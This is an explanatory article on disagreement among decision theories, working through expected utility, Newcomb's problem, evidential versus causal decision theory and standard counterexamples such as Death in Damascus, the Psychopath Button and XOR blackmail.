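# Disagreement among decision theories, and how far to trust conclusions that depend on them

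## What decision theories say and where they part ways

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A decision theory starts from a person's beliefs and aims and ranks the available acts by how rational it would be to choose them. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have developed several such theories, which agree on most everyday choices. They conflict in cases where an act is a sign of something good but does nothing to bring it about, and decades of argument have not settled which theory is right.

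Disagreement among decision theories matters in practice because some arguments about whether to vote, or whether to cooperate with agents one can never contact, succeed under one theory and fail under another. While the theories remain in dispute, such an argument gives some support to its conclusion, since the theory it relies on may be right, but it doesn't establish that one ought to do what it recommends. Saying anything more exact requires knowing what the theories are and how often they recommend different actions. It helps to begin with what they share.

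### Expected utility

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student who is deciding whether to study for tomorrow's exam. Her credence that she will pass, meaning her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. A utility is a number that measures how much she values an outcome. Passing after an evening of fun has utility 5 for her, passing after an evening of work 1, failing after fun −2, and failing after work −8. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter.

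The expected utility of an act is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed:

- Studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study. In general, the expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all possible states of the world S, of P(S if A) × U(A and S). The notation P(S if A) comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The word "if" is deliberately vague, and most of the dispute between the two oldest theories is about how to interpret it.

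The same article describes a student who argues herself out of studying. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she does better by not studying. In the numbers above, not studying is indeed better both if she passes (5 versus 1) and if she fails (−2 versus −8). An option that does better than another in every possible state dominates it, and choosing a dominant option usually seems sensible. Her mistake is to treat whether she passes as independent of whether she studies.

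Dominance reasoning is therefore safe only if the states are independent of the acts, which can mean two things. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if one's credence in the state is the same whichever act one supposes one performs. It is causally independent if the act does not affect whether the state obtains. Neither kind of independence holds in the exam case, so the student's argument fails under every theory. The theories can disagree when only one kind holds.

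### What is rational and what people do

This section concerns normative decision theory, which studies what people ought to choose, whereas descriptive decision theory studies what they do choose. Expected utility theory remains the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's aims rationally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), though it has serious challengers. Researchers have largely given it up as a description of behaviour.

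The best-known evidence against the claim that people maximise expected utility comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who described two pairs of gambles in 1953. In the first pair, the choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, it is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects chose this way.

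That finding shows that the theory fails to describe how people choose, but it leaves open whether they should choose as the theory says. The 17 may have been making a mistake, as people do in arithmetic, or they may have been responding to something about risk that the theory wrongly ignores. We can't tell which by counting how many people made each choice, nor can we settle the problem that split decision theory in two that way.

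### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory, devised the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined you and forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She cannot change the contents now. You know all this, and you know that she is right 99% of the time.

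| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists thirteen conditions that rule out complications in the puzzle, and three matter most here. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. You care only about the money you receive in this single episode, so you have no reason to build a reputation for later rounds. And you know nothing about yourself that makes the predictor's record a bad guide to your own case.

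The argument for taking both boxes is a dominance argument. The opaque box already either contains $1,000,000 or is empty, and your choice can't change that. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the money is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so you come out $1,000 ahead either way. Nozick sharpened the point by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to do well. Whatever she sees, she would advise you to take both. You know this without hearing from her, so it is hard to see why you should wait for her advice, or why there needs to be a real friend at all.

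The argument for taking only the opaque box is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly leave with a million dollars if you take one box and $1,000 if you take both. Since you want money, that expectation is a reason to take only the opaque box.

Nozick thought both arguments powerful and held that the real task was to explain what is wrong with one of them. In 1974 he reviewed readers' letters about the problem for Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, published as Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 were in favour of one box and 37 in favour of both, while most of the other writers rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent. Many of the one-boxers replied that the dominance argument requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts. "The million is there" is not such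 a state, they wrote, because your credence in it ought to be far higher if you take one box than if you take two. "She predicted correctly" and "she predicted incorrectly" are independent of the acts, but if the problem is described with those states, neither option dominates, because two-boxing pays less if she was right and more if she was wrong.

Nozick had considered this reply in his original essay and rejected it, using a case about inheritance. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene that kills in one's thirties and also produces a bent for scholarship. T did not carry it. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he dies young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball on the ground that choosing scholarship would make it likely that S was his father. The man's choice of career is evidence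 about who his father was but has no effect on it. Nozick concluded that dominance can apply even where probabilistic independence fails, because what matters is whether the act influences the state. He cautioned that whatever makes this case clear and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers the parallel still has to explain why Newcomb's problem feels harder.

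### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two theories grew out of this disagreement. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which draws on Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that you perform it. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose expected causal effects are best. Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished the two theories in a 1978 paper, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. They separated an act's news value, or how glad you should be to learn that you will perform it, from its power to bring about what you want, and they held that rational choice follows the second.

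In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) states the contrast in the notation of modern causal statistics. EDT picks the act a with the highest E(U | A=a), the expected utility given that the agent performs a. CDT picks the act with the highest E(U | do(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. Many writers base both expectations on the agent's credences rather than on the true frequencies.

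A causal model of the case shows the difference between "given that" and "do". Facts about you, such as your education and habits of thought, influence both the predictor's forecast and your choice. Your choice does not influence the forecast, because the forecast came first. Conditioning on one-boxing means considering only the people who one-box, and 99% of them find a million because those background facts link choice to forecast. Intervening means removing the background's influence on the choice, setting the choice directly, and leaving everything else unchanged, so the probability of each forecast stays the same.

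EDT's calculation for Newcomb's problem, with utility proportional to money, goes as follows:

- E(U | A=one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- E(U | A=both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one box by a wide margin. For CDT, let q be your credence that the million is there:

- E(U | do(one box)) = q × $1,000,000
- E(U | do(both boxes)) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

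Two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000, and the value of q makes no difference to the margin.

| Credence that the million is there | CDT value of one box | CDT value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The bottom row describes someone who is already sure that she will take both boxes. She expects $11,000, the same figure EDT gives for two-boxing, so the theories agree on how much a two-boxer can expect to take home but disagree about what to compare it with. EDT compares it with the $990,000 she would expect on learning that she had taken one box, while CDT compares it with the $10,000 she would expect if she left the visible $1,000 and nothing else changed.

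Stalnaker accepted the consequences in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, later printed as Stalnaker (1980). He wrote that after rationally taking both boxes, you should bet that you have missed the million, although if you had taken one box, you should have bet that you had won it. But this gives you no reason for regret, since by acting otherwise "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". A committed one-boxer will answer that she would rather be the person with good odds of having won the million.

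### How good the predictor has to be

Nozick thought the problem would divide people only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. At an accuracy of 0.6, he supposed, everyone would take both boxes. The arithmetic of EDT does not bear him out. Write R for the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when

R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.05% of the time leaves EDT indifferent, and any improvement on that tips it to one box. At 60% the figures are already $600,000 against $401,000. The threshold is so low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. With a ratio of only ten to one it would rise to 55%, which is still not much better than a coin.

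EDT and CDT can conflict even when an act carries only a little evidence about something valuable that it does not affect. Such evidence is much easier to come by than a perfect prediction, so the conflict does not require a nearly infallible predictor. Neal argues that a predictor of modest skill could work with present-day means by sorting people into categories, since most traits, presumably including a taste for one-boxing, vary from group to group. The experiment is unlikely to be funded, but its feasibility would weaken a common complaint about Newcomb's problem. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has called the problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, which would be hard to deny if the predictor had to be nearly infallible.

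### Choosing the output of a procedure

A third family, the logical decision theories, evaluates the possible outputs of one's decision procedure, whereas EDT and CDT evaluate acts. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the rule as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." Suppose the predictor makes her forecast by working out, at least roughly, what your decision procedure will output. Then her forecast and your act both depend on what that procedure outputs in this situation. If it outputs one-boxing, she has most likely put the million in the box, so one-boxing is the better output. EDT also recommends one-boxing, but it requires only that the act be evidence about the forecast, not that the forecast depend on the procedure. The best-known members of the family, functional and updateless decision theory, develop the idea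 in different ways and have their own difficulties.

### When the theories agree

EDT weights outcomes by P(S | a) and CDT by P(S | do(a)). If these probabilities are equal for every relevant state and available act, the two theories assign the same expected utilities and so recommend the same acts. The probabilities are equal whenever an act is evidence only about what it causes.

In the exam case, if the student's credences of 0.9 and 0.2 reflect only the effect of studying on her chances, then supposing that she studies gives the same numbers as supposing that something makes her study, and both theories favour studying. The theories disagree if most of the gap exists because diligent people study and would mostly pass anyway, and making an average student study would raise the chance of passing only from 0.5 to 0.6. If the student doesn't know which sort of person she is, EDT still uses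 0.9 and 0.2 and still favours studying. CDT uses 0.6 and 0.5, which gives −2.6 for studying and 1.5 for an evening of fun, so it favours the evening of fun.

In real life, she would have some idea whether she is diligent, because she has years of marks behind her and knows whether she tends to do the reading. If she already knows that she is diligent, tonight's decision gives her no further evidence about it, and the only remaining link between studying and passing is the effect of studying itself. The theories then agree again. Defenders of EDT have generalised this into the tickle defence. It holds that a hidden factor that influences a choice does so through desires or inclinations the chooser can notice, and that once she has noticed them, the act gives her no further evidence of the factor.

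EDT and CDT can agree in this way even in a Newcomb-like set-up. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her choice is then no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends that she take the thousand.

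The tickle defence, however, works only if the chooser knows her own beliefs and desires and how they lead to her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two theories can still diverge if the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does. For the logical theories to agree as well, nothing else in the situation can depend on what her decision procedure would yield, here or in other circumstances. The decision whether to carry an umbrella normally meets all these conditions, because the weather and the decision share no cause that the walker has overlooked, and nothing at stake depends on a prediction of her choice.

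Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) can disagree about what to do when other people are likely to choose as one does. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if neither had. If both prisoners confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight. They cannot communicate, and each cares only about his own sentence, but they are alike enough that each is 80% confident the other will choose as he does. On EDT, a prisoner should stay silent, because he expects to serve 2.4 years if he does and 4 if he confesses. On CDT, he should confess, because his choice cannot affect his partner's, and confessing saves him three years if his partner confesses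 and one year if his partner stays silent.

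## The main objections to causal and evidential decision theory

Critics of CDT look for cases where it ignores a connection between act and outcome that seems to matter, while critics of EDT look for cases where it responds to one that seems irrelevant. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an objection to CDT when the players are exact copies of each other instead of merely similar.

### Identical programs

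Suppose you are a computer program that wants money for itself. Someone copies you exactly, runs the copy far away, and gives you both the same inputs. Each program can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Both are deterministic, so unless one malfunctions, they will make the same choice.

EDT recommends sending the money, since you expect to receive $1,000,000 if you send and $1,000 if you don't. CDT recommends taking the $1,000. If p is your credence that the copy sends, the expected value of sending under CDT is p × $1,000,000, and the expected value of taking the $1,000 is $1,000 higher, whatever p is.

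That looks wrong because CDT's comparison relies on outcomes that cannot occur. If p is 0.01, CDT values sending at $10,000, although you know that you would receive a million if you sent. Causalists often say that two-boxers do poorly in Newcomb's problem because the predictor rewards irrationality, but nobody in this case is rewarding irrationality. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), discuss a version with psychological twins and argue that CDT wrongly dismisses a correlation that exists because both agents run the same procedure. Functional decision theory is their attempt to take that correlation into account.

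Causalists answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does for twins, that cooperating is a sign of the other player's cooperation but doesn't cause it. Howard Sobel argued that this holds even if the correlation is perfect. Whatever the copy did, you would have had $1,000 more if you had taken the money. This answer requires that if you had taken the money, the copy would still have sent its million, even though the same program can't give two different outputs for the same inputs. Causalists accept this oddity because they hold fixed whatever an act doesn't influence, even if the resulting combination is impossible. If determinism is true of people, the same oddity arises for human choices.

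### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Arif Ahmed based an objection on that point in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of an article he published in 2014. In his example, Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does, but that she still acts freely. She can raise or lower her hand, and each movement places a bet on P. P is the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

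| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | +$10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | +$1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does now affects the world of 10 million BC. Raising her hand leaves her $9 better off whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends it however likely she thinks P is. Yet she knows that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. CDT therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

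One might reply that the +$10 and −$10 outcomes are impossible and should not count, and that CDT would then favour lowering the hand. Ahmed answers that a causalist isn't entitled to drop them. Before choosing, Suzie has some credence in P, and because her act has no effect on P, CDT uses that same credence to evaluate both acts. Denying determinism doesn't help either. Suppose the laws only make it 80% likely that the past matches what she does. A match pays −$1 for raising and +$1 for lowering, and a mismatch pays +$3 for raising and −$3 for lowering. Raising then loses 20 cents on average and lowering gains 20 cents, but CDT still favours raising because it is $2 better whatever the past was like.

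Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the bet on, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower the hand. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends CDT, suspects that the wording misleads people. He argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that if the bookmaker settles the bet by watching Suzie's hand, the payoff depends on her hand and not on the past, so CDT also recommends lowering it. If the bet is instead about a particular physical state of the ancient world, P works like the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and Schwarz leans towards raising the hand. Ahmed's informal poll is weak evidence, since his respondents may have had the first kind of bet in mind.

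A companion case about the laws of nature troubles Schwarz much more. You have strong evidence for a deterministic theory D. Raising your hand affirms D, keeping it down denies D, and you care only about affirming truths and denying falsehoods. It seems obvious that you should affirm D. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that no theory in a large class can recommend both affirming D and making the causalist choice in a Newcomb problem about the past. The class contains every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that one performs it, which includes EDT and the standard forms of CDT.

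Let H be the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state which, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. Write P(X if raise) and P(X if down) for your credence in X on the supposition of each act. The argument can be put as three inequalities:

1. P(D if raise) ≤ P(H if raise), because if you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true.
2. P(H if raise) ≤ P(H if down). This comes from the Newcomb problem, where you would gain a large prize if H is true and a small one for keeping your hand down. Causalists must keep the hand down however lopsided the prizes are, and they can do so only if supposing that they raise it makes H no more probable.
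3. P(H if down) ≤ P(not-D if down), because if your hand stays down and H is true, D must be false.

It follows that P(D if raise) ≤ P(not-D if down), so affirming D is no more likely to be right than denying it, however strong the evidence for D. EDT avoids this result by rejecting the second inequality, since it recommends raising the hand when the prize for H is large enough.

Causalists have proposed several replies, each with a drawback. Cian Dorr holds that if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, the distant past would have been different. A version of CDT built on that view gives Ahmed's preferred answers in both cases. Schwarz objects that your act would not cause the better past, so it is hard to see why that past counts in favour of the act. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren offer two repairs, one of which adds impossible worlds to the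 standard account of what would have happened if you had acted otherwise. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what you should do in either case.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, instead disputes the proof's assumption that a causalist must approach both problems by causal supposition from the same initial credences. Her reason is that an act's causal expected utility can depend on how confident the chooser is of performing it, so deliberation can change the calculation. These defenders disagree about which intuition to give up, so causalists have no agreed answer to the case about the laws.

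### Death in Damascus

The dependence that Fusco uses in CDT's defence also causes trouble for it. In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced, CDT's recommendation reverses whenever the chooser becomes confident of following it. Levinstein and Soares give a version with numbers. You are in Damascus, and Death tells you that he will come for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You die if you and Death are in the same city, and you value your life at $1,000. Death predicts your choices perfectly. Yesterday he chose the city where he predicted you would be, and he can't change his choice now.

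Suppose you are 90% confident that you will stay. You should then be 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus, and your choice has no effect on where he will be. CDT values the acts as follows:

- Staying: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100
- Fleeing: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

Fleeing looks far better. But once you are confident that you will flee, you should expect Death to be in Aleppo, so staying looks better. CDT therefore favours the other act, whichever one you settle on.

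James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, drawing on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, replied that you shouldn't act on the first calculation but should revise your credences and calculate again. Seeing that fleeing looks better is evidence that you will flee, and therefore about where Death is. If you adjust gradually, you reach an equilibrium, where further calculation gives you no reason to change your mind. In this case, you reach it when you are 50.05% confident that you will stay, because each act is then worth $499.50. Joyce holds that you may then do either. Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells you only what to believe at that point and leaves open which act is rational.

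This gives CDT a coherent account of unstable choices, but its verdict is still odd. You are certain to die in whichever city you choose, yet CDT values each option at about half the value of your life, and on Joyce's view you may pay $1 to die in Aleppo. EDT recommends staying in Damascus and keeping the dollar, because you will die either way. A causalist can say that if Death were in Damascus, fleeing would save you. That is true, but you also know that he won't be there if you flee.

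### The Psychopath Button

The options in Damascus differ by only a dollar, but in a case Andy Egan published in 2007, one option is safe and the other is probably fatal. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live alongside them than die. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but he is very confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

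Suppose not pressing has utility 0, and pressing has utility 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. Suppose also that his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.02 given that he doesn't. He initially thinks there is about a 3% chance that he will press, so his overall credence that he is a psychopath is about 0.05.

Pressing has no effect on whether Paul is a psychopath, so CDT uses his overall credence that he is one and values pressing at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5. Not pressing is worth 0, so under CDT he should press. EDT uses his credence given that he presses and values pressing at 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5, so under EDT he should not. CDT's advice seems absurd because Paul would almost certainly kill himself by following it.

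The recommendation changes once Paul treats his own inclination to press as evidence about himself:

| Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | CDT value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| about 0 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 0.076 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.485 | −43.4 |
| about 1 | 0.95 | −94.5 |

If Paul deliberates as Joyce recommends, he stops at the middle row, where pressing and not pressing are equally good. CDT no longer requires him to press, but on Joyce's view it permits him to. That still seems too permissive when pressing would probably kill him and he would lose nothing by refraining.

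Defenders have answered Egan in other ways. Bales (2020) argues that, on a popular account of intentions, the objection fails if the options a decision theory evaluates are intentions. Williamson, in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), denies that the button is a counterexample to CDT. Even Ahmed, who wants to refute CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against the theory. If he is right, Paul's case gives someone who is content to take both boxes no new reason to doubt CDT.

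### The seller with two boxes

Someone else can also profit from an unstable choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer cares only about his expected winnings and cannot make his choice unpredictable to her.

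According to CDT, he should buy a box. Since he can take at most one box, the seller must have filled at least one of them, so his credences that each box contains $3 add up to at least 1. He must therefore have a credence of at least ½ for one of the boxes. His choice can't change the contents, so the expected value CDT assigns to buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

But a box the buyer pays for contains money only 25% of the time, so on average he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 to the seller. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is worth only 75 cents. Under EDT, he would buy nothing. The seller can profit with any success rate above 50% if she adjusts the prize. At 55%, for example, she profits with any prize between $2 and about $2.22.

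In a second version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A CDT buyer who knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday expects to lose 25 cents on it, and he can't bind himself in advance to refuse. He therefore pays the 20 cents, a certain loss that he could have avoided by turning down both offers.

People are fairly predictable in practice, although a causalist might deny that anyone could predict a rational buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that, by October 2020, had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer with a coin whose result the seller can't foresee can choose a box by tossing it and gain at least 50 cents on average. The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss a coin.

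In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that CDT, properly understood, doesn't recommend buying, because a choice should maximise expected utility at the moment it is made, and the argument relies on the buyer's credences before he deliberates. If the buyer is confident that he will buy the first box, the second looks better, and vice versa. If he is confident that he will buy neither, both boxes probably contain $3 and buying looks attractive. So he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than a follower of EDT.

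If she can foresee it, no act or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is better than buying a box in that case, but could also understand the view that no option is then either permitted or forbidden. The reply therefore protects CDT from the charge that it recommends a losing purchase, but leaves it without a clear recommendation in the version that suits the seller best. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss another modification that does give one. The buyer considers several probability distributions over the contents of the boxes and judges each option by the distribution least favourable to it. He then buys nothing, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

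Other defenders call the 20-cent version an unfair test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can carry out a whole sequence of choices at will, and that on a common view a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. Schwarz makes a similar point in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which treats future acts as if another person performed them. On Monday the buyer can't control what he will do on Tuesday, so paying 20 cents to avoid a larger expected loss may be sensible. This is a reasonable defence of Monday's payment, but it doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one choice. Philosophers also dispute whether losing money refutes a theory of rationality.

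### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

EDT avoids all these losses because it takes into account everything an act indicates. The standard objection to it is that some of those indications are irrelevant to what one should do. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that smokers get cancer more often only because a certain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan would enjoy smoking, which is worth 10 to her, while cancer would cost her 1,000. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.20 given that she smokes and 0.02 given that she doesn't. On those figures, EDT seems to value the options as follows:

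- Smoking: 10 − 0.20 × 1,000 = −190
- Abstaining: −0.02 × 1,000 = −20

So EDT appears to tell her to abstain, but abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Whether or not she has the lesion, she is better off by 10 if she smokes, so CDT recommends smoking. The same structure arises whenever a medical condition causes both an illness and an attractive but harmless behaviour. Such cases seem closer to ordinary life than Newcomb's predictor, and many people who would take one box would not give up a harmless pleasure because of a statistic like this.

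The usual reply is the tickle defence mentioned earlier. Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s, and in Susan's case it goes as follows:

1. The lesion influences whether Susan smokes by giving her a craving, the "tickle".
2. She can notice the craving before she decides.
3. When she notices it, she raises her credence that she will get cancer to, say, 0.21. That is bad news, but she has it already, whatever she goes on to do.
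4. Among people with the craving, those who smoke get cancer no more often than those who abstain. In the usual terminology, the craving "screens off" the act from the disease: P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving).
5. EDT now values smoking at 10 − 210 = −200 and abstaining at −210, so it recommends smoking, as CDT does.

The first two steps are the weak ones. David Lewis and John Pollock objected that some people don't know their own desires or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should advise them too. Paul Horwich pointed out that even someone who knows her desires may not know how they lead to her choices. If the lesion also affects how readily people give in to a craving, then giving in is further evidence of the lesion, and the fourth step fails.

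Eells responded with a version in which Susan keeps updating on her own deliberation. Sobel argued that this still doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case. He also objected that where EDT reaches the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason. He would say that Susan should smoke because smoking is harmless, not because she noticed a craving first.

The defence may also support a conclusion that some evidentialists don't want. Eells used the same reasoning to argue that EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Evidentialists who want EDT to match CDT's advice without relying on causation can welcome this result, but those who prefer EDT because it recommends taking one box have to explain why self-knowledge removes the evidence in Susan's case but not in Newcomb's. A possible explanation is that the predictor foresees the choice itself, including any part of it that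 self-examination would miss, whereas a lesion normally acts through a desire.

*Egan and Agents*, a paper on Egan's counterexamples to both theories, proposes a test for when an agent's conditional credences would mislead her, and replaces misleading ones with fictional credences that are equal for every act. The revised theory no longer counts the act as evidence in such cases. The same is true in Newcomb problems, so the theory loses the feature that draws one-boxers to EDT.

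Ahmed examines the supposedly realistic cases one by one. According to Schwarz, he denies that most of them are real conflicts between the theories and accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where EDT recommends cooperating and neither answer is obviously wrong. If he is right, EDT gives no plainly bad advice in everyday medical cases, though its critics can still object to its advice in invented cases.

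### XOR blackmail

Levinstein and Soares present an invented case in which the tickle defence gives little help. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether you would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if, and only if, exactly one of these conditions holds:

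- the house has no termites, and you will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and you will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter states this rule. The name comes from the logical operation XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If the predictor makes no mistakes, there are four possibilities:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
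| You would pay on receiving the letter | No letter; you lose $1,000,000 | Letter; you lose $1,000 |
| You would refuse | Letter; you lose $1,000,000 | No letter; you lose nothing |

Suppose the letter arrives. Given that you pay, you can be confident that there are no termites, so you expect to lose $1,000, whereas given that you refuse, you can be confident that there are termites, so you expect to lose $1,000,000. On EDT, you should therefore pay. On CDT, you should refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites and leaves you $1,000 worse off either way.

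Paying looks like a mistake when you consider homeowners as a group. People who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse. If 1% of houses have termites, those who would pay lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, while those who would refuse lose $10,000. Willingness to pay affects only which homeowners receive the letter. The tickle defence helps little here because the predictor forecasts the payment itself, not a craving that the homeowner could notice beforehand.

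An evidentialist can answer that you are choosing after the letter has arrived, not setting a policy for homeowners in general. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Before any letter came, EDT would have recommended committing to refuse, since that lowers your expected loss by $990. Once the letter arrives, it recommends paying. Oesterheld and Conitzer list the case among those that show EDT to be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it recommends committing to one act in advance and then a different act when the time comes.

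They don't think every inconsistency of this kind is a serious fault. CDT has one too, since it recommends paying to commit yourself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examines you, but taking both boxes afterwards. In each case an event explains the change. Once the prediction is made, you can no longer causally affect what is in the box, and once the letter arrives, your payment becomes evidence about termites. This reply answers the charge of arbitrariness, but someone who thought it foolish to pay for good news about their house will probably still think so.

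### Managing the news

Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", because it values acts for what they indicate about matters they can't improve. This doesn't mean that EDT recommends fooling yourself. Under EDT, a pill that made you believe your house was sound would be worthless, because taking it is no evidence that the house is sound.

The termite case counts more strongly against EDT if, after getting the letter, you can have the house inspected for free before deciding whether to pay. Once you knew whether you had termites, you shouldn't pay under EDT, because paying could no longer be evidence about them. So having the inspection means you won't pay, and someone who gets the letter and doesn't pay almost certainly has termites. Under EDT, you should therefore turn down the inspection and pay. Yet free information that bears directly on a decision ought to be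 worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

Evidentialists can reply that Lewis's contrast between improving the world and learning about it is less clear than it seems. If determinism is true, the past and the laws have already settled the future, so someone who makes a sandwich is also finding out what was always going to happen. Causalists answer that making the sandwich causes it to exist, whereas paying a blackmailer doesn't cause the payer's house to be sound. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two sides dispute whether that causal difference should matter to a rational chooser. The same question divided them over Newcomb's problem, so Lewis's charge can't settle it without further argument.

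### Which objections have answers

No reply to these objections is generally accepted, but some are much more successful than others. The tickle defence largely answers the smoking lesion objection for a chooser who knows her own desires and how she acts on them, but not for people who lack that knowledge. Deliberation to equilibrium answers the claim that CDT must recommend that Paul press the button or that the seller's customer buy. It doesn't settle what they should do instead, and causalists disagree about that, as they do about what to do in Death in Damascus.

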